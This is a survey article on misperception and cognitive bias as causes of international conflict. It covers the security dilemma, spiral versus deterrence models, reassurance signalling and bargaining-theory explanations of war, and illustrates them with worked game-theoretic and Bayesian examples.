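# Misperception and cognitive bias as explanations of international conflict

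## What counts as misperception, and when it causes a war

In the study of international relations, misperception means a government's false belief about what other states want, how strong they are, or how they will react to its actions. Since the 1950s, some scholars have argued that such beliefs cause, or at least help to cause, many wars. Others think most of those wars would have happened anyway, because the two sides wanted incompatible things or could not trust each other to keep a bargain. The dispute is about how many wars would have been avoided if leaders had held more accurate beliefs.

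No one has established how often misperception causes war. Robert Jervis, the political scientist who did most to found the subject, doubted that anyone could draw definitive conclusions about it, because there are too many kinds of war and too many kinds of misperception (*War and Misperception*, 1988). It is still possible to say what an error would have to look like to cause a war, and that rules out much of what passes for evidence.

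No government stands above states, so a state under attack has no higher authority to turn to for protection. Scholars call this condition anarchy, by which they mean the lack of a ruler rather than chaos. Each state therefore watches the others' capabilities (troops, weapons and money, but also morale and leadership, which are harder to measure) and tries to guess their intentions and their resolve, which is how much loss and risk they will accept over an issue. Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to make the attacker lose more than it could gain, and it works only if the opponent believes the threat. When writers in this field say that a state "fears" or "believes" something, they mean that the people who decide for it do.

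### The security dilemma and the school that grew from it

A state that builds a railway to its border to rush defenders there could also use it to invade. Its neighbour cannot tell why the line was built, so it moves more troops to the border, and the first state ends up less safe than before. This is the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes another less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gave the standard account of when the dilemma is severe. It is at its worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. It nearly disappears when defenders have the advantage and the two kinds of preparation are easy to tell apart.

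Neither side in the railway story has to make a mistake. The neighbour does not know what the railway is for, and assuming the best could be fatal. The neighbour is mistaken if it becomes certain that an invasion is coming, and the builder is mistaken if it cannot imagine why anyone would mind the railway.

The German scholar John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, and the British historian Herbert Butterfield described the same problem at about the same time. Butterfield traced it to fear and human sinfulness and saw it at the root of all war, while Herz traced it to anarchy and thought some wars had other causes. The usual example in support of Herz is Nazi Germany, whose aims no reassurance could have met.

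Jervis brought psychology into the subject by looking in statesmen for the habits psychologists had found in how people handle information. He did this first in a 1968 article, *Hypotheses on Misperception*, and then in the 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Richard Ned Lebow's *Between Peace and War* (1981) and a 1985 volume by Jervis, Lebow and Janice Stein, *Psychology and Deterrence*, gave more weight to what leaders need to believe. Economists have since taken up the subject too. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2025), Acemoglu and Wolitzky build mathematical models of misperception and mistrust in the security dilemma.

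### What the word covers

Jervis used "misperception" broadly, for inaccurate inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react to one's policies. In *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), the political scientist Arthur Stein limits the word to misreading information about the present, and treats wrong forecasts as normal for people who must act before they know the future. His example is President Kennedy, who during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 put the chance of war between one in three and one in two. It would be odd to conclude that Kennedy had misperceived anything because no war came.

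The example is fair, but the distinction is hard to apply in practice because a forecast of how a rival will react is largely a belief about what the rival wants now. The broad definition is more useful, as long as we remember that a single failed forecast proves very little.

In *Misperception and the Causes of War*, the political scientist Jack Levy (1983) classified misperceptions by whether they concern capabilities or intentions, and whether they concern an adversary or a third state. Each type can lead to war in a different way.

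| False belief | How it can lead to war |
|---|---|
| The adversary is weaker than it is | Leaders expect a quick, cheap victory and start a war they would otherwise have avoided |
| The adversary is stronger than it is | The state arms to close an imaginary gap and the rival arms in reply; or it turns conciliatory, and the rival concludes that it will not fight |
| The adversary is more hostile than it is | Arms and threats provoke a state that had no plan to attack; in a crisis, leaders strike first because they expect a blow |
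| The adversary is less hostile or less resolute than it is | Leaders push too hard, expecting a retreat; or they neglect to arm and to deter |
| Outsiders will stay out | Leaders plan for a local war and get a wide one |
| Allies will come in | Leaders take risks on the strength of help that never arrives |

Levy judged three errors most likely to produce war by miscalculation: military overconfidence, underrating the chance that outsiders will intervene, and underrating what the war will cost. All three directly affect the decision to fight, though even overconfidence is not enough by itself, since leaders must also think the prize is worth having. Levy considered exaggerating an enemy's hostility the most common error, but it leads to war less directly, through rearmament, threats or a first strike. Jervis also thought states overrate hostility more often than they underrate it. He added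 that exaggerating an enemy's hostility while underrating its strength is especially dangerous. A leader who makes both errors will think a war is necessary and winnable.

False beliefs have several sources, which discussions of misperception often conflate. One is ignorance. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub's work on secret alliances. A state that does not know its opponent has a hidden ally will overrate its own chances however carefully it reasons. Another source is cognitive bias, a tendency to err in one predictable direction, which can persist even after a full briefing. Van Evera's lecture notes, *What Were They Thinking?*, list several biases drawn from Jervis's work: governments attribute their own harsh conduct to circumstances and a rival's to its character, cling to outdated beliefs, and see more central direction in a rival's conduct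 than there was. A third source is motivated bias, which is believing what one needs to believe. Jervis's *Psychology and Security* gives the example of the Bush administration before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its members felt a serious threat, and in Jervis's view they could not let themselves see that the occupation would probably be long and costly, because seeing it would have cast doubt on the whole venture. He concedes that his earlier work tried to force such cases into purely cognitive terms.

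The source of a misperception matters because different sources need different remedies. Information corrects ignorance, and pointing out a habit of reasoning might change it. With motivated bias, the belief tends to follow the policy. Jervis observes that estimates of an enemy's strength are often the result of a policy rather than the basis for it. A leader whose estimate is corrected may then simply find another reason to go ahead.

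### False, unreasonable, decisive

To show that misperception caused a war, a historian has to establish that a leader went to war holding a false belief, that the belief was unreasonable given the evidence available at the time, and that correcting it would have changed the leader's choice and averted the war.

It is often hard to establish that a belief was false. Historians must first work out what a statesman believed, as opposed to what he wanted others to think he believed, and then establish the truth to compare it with. Levy thought this manageable for capabilities, because war tests them. Intentions are much harder to establish. Clear statements of intent are rare, and a government may have no settled plan and be deciding as it goes, in which case anyone who credits it with a plan, peaceful or aggressive, is mistaken. Beliefs about probabilities are harder still to judge. As Jervis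 notes, someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance is not proved wrong when it fails to happen once.

A judgment can be correct without being reasonable. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office when Hitler took power, correctly concluded very early that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. Yet Jervis doubts that he reasoned better or had more evidence than the military officials who disagreed with him. Vansittart's own explanation was that he "knew the Germans better". A sound analysis can also reach a false conclusion. Levy applies both standards to military estimates, counting a wrong estimate as a misperception only if leaders ignored the uncertainties, if psychological, institutional or cultural pressures distorted the figures, or if the estimate was too far out for bad luck to explain.

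Decisiveness is the hardest to show, and writers most often skip it. Arthur Stein used simple game theory to examine it in a 1982 article, "When Misperception Matters", which he later expanded in *Why Nations Cooperate*. Two states in a crisis can each concede or stand firm, so there are four outcomes: they compromise, the first gives way, the second gives way, or they fight.

Take the United States and Japan in 1940–41. Stein adopts an earlier reading by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, on which each government ranked the outcomes in this order:

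1. the other side gives way;
2. war;
3. compromise;
4. giving way alone.

If the rival is going to concede, standing firm brings a government its best outcome instead of its third-best. If the rival is going to stand firm, standing firm brings the second-best instead of the worst. So each government does better by standing firm whatever the other does, which game theorists call having a dominant strategy. Each may have badly misread the other and been astonished to find itself at war, but neither would have acted differently with perfect knowledge of the other's preferences. A government's surprise therefore shows that it held a wrong belief, but not that the belief affected its decision.

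Misperception can change a state's choice only if its best move depends on what its rival will do. Stein describes two kinds of such states. A reciprocator concedes to states that concede and stands firm against those that don't. An opportunist stands firm against a state that will yield and yields to one that won't. If either wrongly thinks its rival's choice is already fixed, an avoidable war can follow in two ways. A reciprocator may mistake another reciprocator for a committed aggressor and refuse an available compromise, which is roughly what scholars call the spiral model. Or an opportunist may mistake a reciprocator for a state that will yield no matter what, which is roughly the deterrence model. Stein puts North Korea's 1950 invasion of the South in the second group.

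Misperception can also prevent war. An opportunistic state gives way if it wrongly believes that its rival will never back down. Stein suggests that the Soviet withdrawal of missiles from Cuba may have been such a case, if the Americans were less ready to fight than they looked. Van Evera mentions states that do not know they are in danger, and so do not start wars they might have started to escape it. He thinks, however, that misperception raises the risk of war more often than it lowers it.

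Stein then applied the test to nine games that Snyder and Diesing had drawn from historical crises, and concluded that misperception neither created conflict between the adversaries nor turned their crises into wars. This is the weakest part of his case, because the calculation assumes that leaders know these nine games are the only possible ones, a demanding assumption for a cabinet in the middle of a crisis.

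Levy raised two broader objections. First, Stein showed that misperception leads to war only under narrow conditions, but those conditions may be common in practice, and a model cannot show how often they occur. Second, a government's ranking of war above compromise already contains beliefs about who would win and how great the losses would be. If those beliefs are false, a strategy can look dominant only because of that error. So the test has to cover the beliefs behind the preferences as well as the beliefs about the other side. Jervis thinks this objection does not change the answer in the Japanese case. Japan's leaders did overrate their chances, since they wrongly expected the United States to settle for a limited war, but they saw giving up China as equivalent to giving up national survival, and he thinks they would have attacked even without expecting to win.

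### Wars that need no error

Jervis argues that a war can have a loser without anyone having made a mistake, because the loser may still have had reason to fight. Some governments have valued fighting for its own sake. Others might prefer losing a province in battle to handing it over, for the sake of honour or to survive politically at home. A government might even fight a war it expects to lose in order to show third parties that it is risky to provoke, since it will fight even from a weak position. Jervis admits that examples of this last motive seem rare.

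Gambles are the more common case. Suppose a state values victory at 100, defeat at −60, and the concession that would avoid war at −40. If *p* is its chance of winning, fighting is worth 100*p* − 60(1 − *p*), which is better than −40 whenever *p* is above one in eight. A government that correctly put its chances at one in five would fight, and would usually lose, without having misjudged anything. It would fight because defeat is only a little worse than the concession. Jervis thinks states mostly go to war because they are pessimistic about what will happen if they don't. Japan won the war it started against Russia in 1904, but beforehand its army had put the odds at fifty-fifty and its navy had expected to lose half its ships.

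For the same reason, the number of defeats does not show how often leaders misjudged their chances. J. David Singer and Melvin Small, in figures that Levy cites, found that the side that started the war lost in 30 to 35 percent of interstate wars since 1816. If every one of those governments had correctly put its chances at about two in three, about a third would still have lost. The same figure would also appear if they had all been certain of victory, and therefore grossly overconfident. Only evidence of what leaders expected beforehand can distinguish between these cases.

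Calling war a gamble doesn't fully explain it, because two governments that can see the odds could split the stakes accordingly and avoid the losses of fighting. Bargaining theorists answer that a state may be unable to credibly share private information about its strength or resolve, or that nobody can make it keep the settlement later (a commitment problem). Either can lead to war between leaders who have reasoned correctly from what they know.

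There is also less evidence about peace, because scholars study crises that ended in war far more than quiet relationships. Stein warns that anyone who looks only at those crises is certain to misjudge the effects of misperception, since the sample leaves out the errors that prevented wars. Jervis makes a similar complaint and guesses that countries that get along probably do so more because routine constrains their dealings than because they understand each other.

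## Spirals, deterrence failures and worst-case reasoning

The spiral model describes how fear can lead two states, A and B, to arm against and threaten each other, and so end up in a war neither wanted.

1. A worries that B might attack some day, and arms to be safe.
2. A knows it has no designs on B, and takes for granted that B knows this too.
3. B knows nothing of the kind. It sees new weapons across the border and arms in its turn.
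4. A looks for an explanation. As A sees it, B has no reason to be afraid, so B must be planning something.
5. A arms further and begins to threaten. B, reasoning in the same way, does likewise.

In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis observes that leaders find other states' intentions hard to read but think their own are obvious, especially when they are peaceful. They therefore rarely consider how their own conduct looks to the other side. In 1950, as American troops moved towards the Yalu, the river between Korea and China, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the Chinese would not intervene to defend themselves because they understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, according to Jervis, American leaders had already ruled out fear as a motive, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

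### Opposite cures

In the deterrence model, an aggressor makes a demand and the defender gives way, hoping to satisfy it. The aggressor concludes that threats work and demands more. When the defender finally stands firm, the aggressor mistakes the warning for a bluff and goes too far, and war follows. Van Evera's lecture handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* points out that this sequence requires two false beliefs, the defender's about what concessions will achieve and the aggressor's about the final warning. The spiral requires only one, that punishment will improve the other side's behaviour.

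If fear drives the adversary, threats make the conflict worse and concessions are safer; if greed drives it, the reverse is true. Proponents of the spiral and deterrence models can both accept this. Jervis argues that their long quarrel was mostly about what the adversary wanted, which during the Cold War meant the Soviet Union, and much less about how states behave. The same person could even hold both views. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis notes that the strategist Thomas Schelling stressed reassurance when he wrote about arms control and firmness when he wrote about deterrence. The two are compatible in theory, since a threat to retaliate works only alongside a promise not to attack first, but in practice they often conflict.

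A government has to work out which kind of adversary it faces. The handout suggests asking whether the other state is an aggressor, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether granting its demands would help it take more later. However, some aggressors do not know they are aggressors. The handout's example is Kaiser Wilhelm II's Germany, which forgot each act of aggression as soon as it was over. Concessions may be safer with such a state, because it will not conclude that the other side recognized its aggression and gave in out of fear.

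Some adversaries fit neither model. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, sorts states separately by whether they are greedy, meaning that they want to expand for reasons other than safety, and by whether they are insecure. The deterrence model describes greedy states that feel secure, and the spiral model describes insecure states that are not greedy. A state can be both greedy and insecure, in which case threats make it more fearful and concessions increase its desire to expand.

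Firmness can also fail when the adversary believes the threat. In the 1960s American officials worked hard to make their threats to North Vietnam credible, but they underestimated how much the North valued reunification, and it was willing to fight the war they threatened. Jervis wants governments to choose policies that avoid disaster even if they have misjudged the adversary, which means mixing threats with reassurance. In 1988 he thought that neither officials nor scholars had really worked out how to do this.

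### Three kinds of spiral

In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never specified what a spiral consists of, and that this hindered research. The first type on Van Evera's own list is the pure security dilemma, in which A knows that its weapons will frighten B but sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera calls this a tragedy because neither side is mistaken, and would rather reserve the name "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception.

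Another kind of spiral comes from the false belief that threats make others give in. Leaders who hold it threaten on purpose, and when the target turns more hostile, they decide that the pressure was too mild. Van Evera includes Wilhelm II and the American air force general Curtis LeMay among these leaders. They believe that states tend to bandwagon (join the side that threatens them), when states more often balance (arm and ally against it).

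The remaining kind comes from ignorance of what the other side cares about. A state harms an interest it did not know the other side had, then mistakes the angry response for unprovoked malice. The Yalu is Van Evera's main example, and Russia's conduct before the Crimean War, in 1853–54, is another. Patriotic schoolbooks contribute to this ignorance, because people who have never learned what their country did to its neighbours cannot see why the neighbours resent it.

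Better judgment cannot help with the tragic kind. It could help with the other two, but each requires judgment about something different. A leader who understood China's fears perfectly could still believe that frightening China would be beneficial, and a leader who knew that threats usually backfire could still make one without realizing it. Van Evera does not estimate how common each kind is, and the examples are a line or two each, so the list is only a guide to what to look for in a case.

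### What to infer from a neighbour's weapons

When A sees B arming, it should become more suspicious. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, specifies how much more.

Suppose A initially thinks the probability that B is hostile is 0.3. Hostile states arm with probability 0.9, and peaceful states that are afraid arm with probability 0.6. The probability that B is hostile and arms is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that B is peaceful and arms is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. After A sees B arm, the probability that B is hostile rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or 0.39. A second independent act of arming raises it to 0.49.

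An observer who makes the mistake in the second step of the spiral does not consider that B might be afraid, and so thinks a peaceful B would arm with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6.

| What A has seen | Chance that B is hostile, if A allows for B's fear | Chance that B is hostile, if A forgets B's fear |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B arms once | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| B arms twice | 0.49 | 0.97 |

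Both observers started with the same suspicion, saw the same things and did the arithmetic correctly, but the second became nearly certain because it used one wrong number for how B sees A.

Even a careful observer can make the separate mistake of counting every round of an arms race as new evidence of hostility, because the acts are rarely independent. If A has armed since B's first act, even a peaceful B will almost certainly arm too, so A learns almost nothing from B's second act about whether B is hostile.

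Restraint is more informative than arming here. If B does *not* arm, the careful observer's estimate drops from 0.30 to about 0.10. But restraint is easy to miss. Jervis remarks that threatening acts tend to be dramatic, while cooperative ones can look like nothing happening, and that American statesmen drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's signing of the Austrian State Treaty in 1955. An observer who notes each new weapon but overlooks each act of restraint will drift towards certainty even if their estimate of B's fear is correct.

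### When assuming the worst is not a mistake

Worst-case inference can mean believing that the other side is hostile, or only acting as if it were. Acting that way can be sensible. Suppose A would lose 100 if a hostile B caught it unprepared, but could prevent the whole loss by spending 5 on arms. Arming is then worthwhile whenever the chance that B is hostile is above 5 percent. A should therefore arm even if it thinks B is very probably peaceful, much as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

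Whether worst-case reasoning is a mistake depends on how badly a state would suffer if it trusted an aggressor. In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the dilemma's strongest driver, and he compares Britain with Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was safe behind the Channel and could wait for an aggressor to show itself, but Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by then. Austria was more suspicious and interfered more, but it had not necessarily reasoned any worse.

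The calculation leaves out the effect of A's weapons on B. The American official Richard Perle once argued that a country unsure of Soviet intentions should build up its forces, since it would lose only some money if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful. That is true only if the buildup does not frighten the Soviets. Suppose that arming creates a one-in-five chance that a peaceful B ends up at war with A, and that A would lose 50 in such a war. Arming is then the better choice only if the chance that B is hostile is above about 14 percent. If the chance of provoking a peaceful B is one in two, the threshold is 24 percent. Both thresholds are well above the original 5 percent but below the 30 percent A started with, so the risk of provocation weakens the case for arming but does not always defeat it.

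Both observers in the table would therefore arm, since their estimates are far above the threshold for arming. One of them has a badly wrong belief because he overlooked B's fear, but the error doesn't change his decision. Suppose instead that A is deciding whether to strike first, and that A loses 60 by striking whatever B intended, but loses 100 by waiting only if B is hostile. Striking is then the better choice when the probability that B is hostile is above 60 percent. After B has armed twice, the observer who allowed for B's fear puts that probability at 49 percent and waits. The one who overlooked it passed 60 percent after B armed once. An error that makes no difference to a government's decision to arm can therefore lead it to attack.

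Officials can also bias a calculation like this by leaving out an option. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum about whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but omitted the possibility that neither would.

### Spirals without bias

The spiral described at the start of this section includes a psychological mistake, but the political scientist Andrew Kydd used game theory to show that a spiral can occur without one. In his *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), each state is either greedy or interested only in security, and its imperfect intelligence about the other leaves it either trusting or fearful. State A therefore knows neither what B wants nor what B thinks A wants. (The 0.6 in the example above is a crude stand-in for the second uncertainty.)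 Both states know that they may be feared, and allow for it. An arms build-up still makes the other side more afraid, with good reason, because greedy states are more likely to build up arms than peaceful ones. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) calls the security dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model.

A simple version from Acemoglu and Wolitzky shows how much trust peace requires. Two states each choose to be peaceful or aggressive. A normal state gets 1 if both are peaceful and 0 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it gets *g*, which is less than 1, and the victim loses *l*. Some states are "bad" and always choose aggression. If μ is the probability that the other state is bad, being peaceful has an expected value of (1 − μ) − μ*l*, and aggression has one of (1 − μ)*g*. Peace is the better choice only when

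μ ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

With *g* at 0.5 and *l* at 2, the limit is 0.2. Each state's estimate of the chance that the other is bad has to be under this limit. If A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is bad, A will be aggressive. B expects this and will be aggressive too, even if B is certain that A would prefer peace. Two normal states then end up in conflict although neither has made a mistake.

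Having one state move first and the other respond helps, because a peaceful opening can then earn a peaceful reply. With the same numbers, the first mover can tolerate up to a 33 percent chance that the other state is bad. That limit falls to 26 percent if there is a 10 percent chance that the other state will misread a peaceful move as aggressive. Once the chance of a misreading passes about 17 percent, moving in turn is worse than moving at the same time.

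None of this establishes how many real conflicts are tragic in this sense, with peaceful states on both sides. In a 2005 book, Kydd concluded that spirals between security seekers probably make up a small proportion of conflicts, and a smaller one as information improves. The intuition is that intelligence is right more often than it is wrong, so pairs of states that end up fighting will mostly include one that was greedy.

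Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that this need not hold when the game goes on for many rounds. The outcome depends on whether a state can tell when the other side has misread it. If it can, two peaceful states will eventually recognize each other as peaceful and settle into peace. If it cannot, and state B misreads state A's peaceful move and responds harshly, A cannot know whether B is hostile or has misunderstood. Conflict can then have a substantial probability of becoming permanent, even when any single misreading is very unlikely. This weakens the general argument that tragic wars are rare, but showing that they are common would take evidence about actual wars.

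### Reassurance

If fear is the problem, a peaceful state should try to prove that it is peaceful. Glaser has argued since the 1990s that states can do this by cutting forces, passing up easy gains or buying weapons useful mainly for defence, because an expansionist would sacrifice more by taking these steps than a state that only wants to be safe. Cooperation is risky, but so is competition, because it guarantees bad relations with a state that might have been friendly. Looking only at the other side's power would therefore be a mistake, according to George Washington University's (2012) summary of Glaser's theory.

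Offensive realists hold that anarchy drives great powers to compete for power whatever their motives. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, objects that Glaser's theory is normative, meaning that it concerns what states ought to do, and does not explain anything. That is a fair complaint about a theory of why wars happen, but we need a normative standard to identify error. If states compete when, by Glaser's reasoning, they should cooperate, something has gone wrong with their judgment or their politics.

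Sceptics also say that the signals cannot work, because an aggressor will copy any gesture that carries little risk, and a frightened state will not dare to make one risky enough to be convincing. Kydd's answer was to start with something of middling importance. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe the game, which has two rounds, the first worth only a fraction of the second. A peaceful state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, while for a hostile state these payoffs are reversed. Either type gets 0 from mutual hostility and −1 from being exploited.

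Suppose each state thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the other is peaceful. In a single round, a peaceful state expects a payoff of −0.4 from cooperating and 0.2 from not cooperating, so it refuses. Suppose instead that there is an earlier round worth half as much, and that each state cooperates in the second round only if the other did so in the first. Over the two rounds, a peaceful state expects 0.2 from cooperating at the start and 0.1 from refusing. A hostile state expects 0.2 from exploiting the other immediately and 0.1 from cooperating first in order to cheat later. Peaceful states therefore cooperate in the first round and hostile states do not, so each state learns the other's type after one round.

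With these payoffs, reassurance works when the first round is worth between 40 and 67 percent of the second. If trust is only 10 percent, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 percent. The range never disappears, which is why Kydd could write that peaceful states can always find a way to reassure each other. But it gets very small, and real governments do not know the payoffs to within a few percent.

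Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. Cooperation worked best at middling stakes, as Kydd predicted, but players cooperated much less than the model implies, and low initial trust did more harm than it implies. Pairs of peaceful players often ended up competing. Yoder and Haynes consider offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states, but they suspect it may describe fairly well how people behave.

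### Can anyone know what a rival intends?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato makes the most thorough case against reassurance in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), arguing that great powers can never be confident that their rivals are peaceful. Only a few people in each government know its plans, and they have reasons to lie. Rosato argues that a state's goals and ideology are unreliable evidence of its intentions, because a state that only wants security may decide to get it by destroying its rivals, and states that share an ideology have fought each other. He finds conduct hard to interpret too. Great powers rarely disarm much, diplomats at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive, and institutions such as the League of Nations did not punish members that broke the rules. Aggressors hide their plans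 to lull others, and peaceful states may act tough to deter attack. Even if a state could read its rival correctly, new leaders or a shift in power could later change the rival's plans. Rosato concludes that if China completes its rise, intense competition with the United States is unavoidable.

Glaser and Kydd were among those who replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015). In one reply, Yoder and Haynes argue that uncertainty about a rival does not justify treating it as certainly hostile, and that a rational state must use whatever evidence it gets. This is hard to deny as a point about belief, but it settles much less about how a state should act. A state that would lose heavily if caught unprepared should still arm even when it is fairly sure that its rival is peaceful, and that is all Rosato needs to explain how an arms race starts.

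Another reply is that weak clues add up, which Rosato disputes in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of a later book. If the earlier observer, who puts the chance of hostility at 30 percent, sees five independent signs of good intent, each one and a half times as likely to come from a peaceful state as from a hostile one, the estimate falls to about 5 percent. This calculation depends on the signs being independent, but a government that is hiding its plans can fake all five at once.

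Rosato also examines pairs of great powers that supposedly trusted each other, such as Germany and Russia under Bismarck, Britain and the United States during their rapprochement, and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds mistrust and competition for advantage in all of them. But these powers were not fighting each other at the time. If great powers are always uncertain about one another, uncertainty cannot explain why they fight at some times and not at others, so Rosato's argument explains rivalry better than it explains war.

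Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, takes a position somewhere between Kydd and Rosato, arguing that showing goodwill is harder than showing resolve but not impossible. A rising state has reason to behave well while it is weak, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do when it is strong. Gestures of goodwill often leave even an honest state more exposed. It can also be hard to tell which issue a gesture is about, so a state that gives way on something minor may still be set on something that matters. All three problems arise in judging China. In an August 2026 exchange, *Correspondence*, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) dispute how far official Chinese statements show that Beijing's aims have stayed the same. The critics answer that even with constant aims, China has become readier to take risks as its capabilities have grown.

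### Conflicts that only look like spirals

Historians who see two states grow steadily more hostile face much the same problem as a state watching a rival arm. The pattern fits a spiral and a real clash of aims equally well, so they can't tell from it alone which one occurred. In Jervis's view, the threats that the United States and Japan exchanged before Pearl Harbor mostly revealed a clash of aims that already existed.

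Historians disagree about the origins of the Seven Years' War, which Britain and France fought from 1756 to 1763. Patrice Higonnet held that nobody wanted it. Each government answered the other's moves in a minor dispute, grew more suspicious, and came to think that far more was at stake than it had first believed. Geoffrey Blainey replied that the two countries had been contesting mastery of North America from the beginning, and that their first moves were small because each underrated the other's willingness to fight and expected to win easily. Blainey's account also includes plenty of misperception, but of the kind the deterrence model describes. Reassurance would not have helped, since both governments wanted the same continent.

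Writing about Germany before 1914, Glaser points out that showing a government wanted war does not refute the spiral model. One would also have to show that something other than insecurity made it want war.

A dispute can become harder to settle as it goes on, even if neither side misreads the other. Once states have contested an issue, their reputations are tied to it, and backing down would hurt them more than it would have at the start. American intelligence analysts saw this problem in Korea in 1953. They thought the Communist powers would probably agree to an armistice if, before any attacks began, they faced a clear choice between concessions and heavy military losses. But it would be very hard to make that choice clear without starting the attacks, and once they began, Communist prestige would be at stake and agreeing would be harder.

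## What bargaining theory explains without any error

Whatever terms end a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to them before fighting. The central puzzle about war, James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is why governments don't find such terms even though they know in advance that war will be costly. He argued that most of the familiar explanations never address this puzzle. If a government expected to gain more than it lost by fighting, that explains why it preferred war to leaving things as they were, but not why the two governments failed to find a settlement that both preferred to war.

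The field has since reorganized around Fearon's question. According to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025), textbooks now teach that war is a failure of bargaining, and the main challenge to this view is doubt about leaders' rationality. The theory matters here because it describes how much war could occur even if leaders made no mistakes.

### The range of settlements

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the war inflicts losses of 0.10 on A and 0.15 on B. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. A therefore prefers any share above 0.50 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.25, which leaves A less than 0.75. So any division that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 is better for both than fighting.

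If *p* is A's chance of winning and the war costs A *a* and B *b*, both sides prefer a settlement to war if it gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so the range exists whenever war is costly. Making A stronger moves the range in A's favour but doesn't close it. Power therefore affects who gets more but has no direct effect on whether there is a war.

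The costs here are relative to the value of the prize. A government that cares intensely about an issue has a small *a* even if it expects to lose many soldiers, which narrows the range. But the range still exists, and this counts against the argument that some rational states are simply deadlocked. In the earlier example of the United States and Japan in 1940–41, each government ranked war above compromise. That ranking treats "compromise" as a single outcome, but many compromises were possible. Even if both governments preferred war to the one under discussion, we still need to know why they could not find another.

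Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling (he allows that Hitler may have been an exception) and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes look indivisible. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over the Spanish throne, which only one candidate could hold. But governments can usually trade one issue for another or pay each other. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), adds that two states could hold a lottery for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as the war would have had, and avoid the destruction of fighting. But the loser would have no reason to hand over the prize, so the real obstacle is that nobody can enforce the result.

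### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Now suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.75, while B puts A's chance at 0.45. A will accept no less than 0.65, and B will concede no more than 0.60, so there is no deal. This is mutual optimism, since the two sides' estimates of their own chances, 0.75 and 0.55, add up to 1.30, which is more than 1. No deal is possible when the gap between the two estimates of A's chance (here 0.30) exceeds the total cost of war (here 0.25).

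Narrowing the gap by 0.06 makes a deal possible again, even if neither side learns the true odds. If A lowers its estimate to 0.69, it will accept 0.59, which B is willing to concede. A small error can therefore be decisive when the gap is only just too wide for a deal. If the two sides' combined costs of war were 0.80, a gap of 0.30 would leave plenty of room for a settlement. Errors about who would win are therefore most dangerous when both sides expect the costs of war to be low.

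Some errors don't cause war. If both governments think A has a 90 percent chance of winning when the true chance is 50 percent, they will agree on a settlement that is unfair to B, but they won't fight. Underestimating the cost of war isn't enough by itself either. If both sides agree on the odds and each expects to lose at least something by fighting, the range of settlements they both prefer to war is narrow but not empty. A much smaller disagreement about the odds can then eliminate that range.

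Correcting an error can start a war. Suppose that A's true chance of winning is 0.45, but A puts it at 0.75 and B puts it at 0.60. Both overestimate A's chance, but their estimates differ by only 0.15, so they can settle. If an adviser persuades B of the true figure while A's estimate stays the same, the gap grows to 0.30, they can no longer settle, and war follows. Better judgment on one side makes peace more likely only if it brings the two estimates closer together.

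### Where the disagreement comes from

Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. He attributed the disagreement to sources of bias, namely moods with no basis in fact, nationalist fervour and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Scholars nevertheless often cite his claim as a rational explanation of war.

Fearon also considers the possibility that analysts with the same facts may reach different forecasts because war is complicated. Such disagreement is a failure of rationality by economists' strict definition, because two perfectly rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner has objected that competent experts with the same facts disagree all the time. If he is right, some disagreements about the odds involve neither secrets nor anything we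 would normally call a mistake.

The remaining source is private information. A government knows things about its weapons, plans and allies that its rival does not, so the two can reach different estimates without either reasoning badly. Private information alone is not a full explanation, because the two governments could share what they know, but Fearon argues that each has reason to mislead the other. A government can get better terms by exaggerating its strength or resolve, and it may need to hide its strengths so that the enemy cannot prepare for them.

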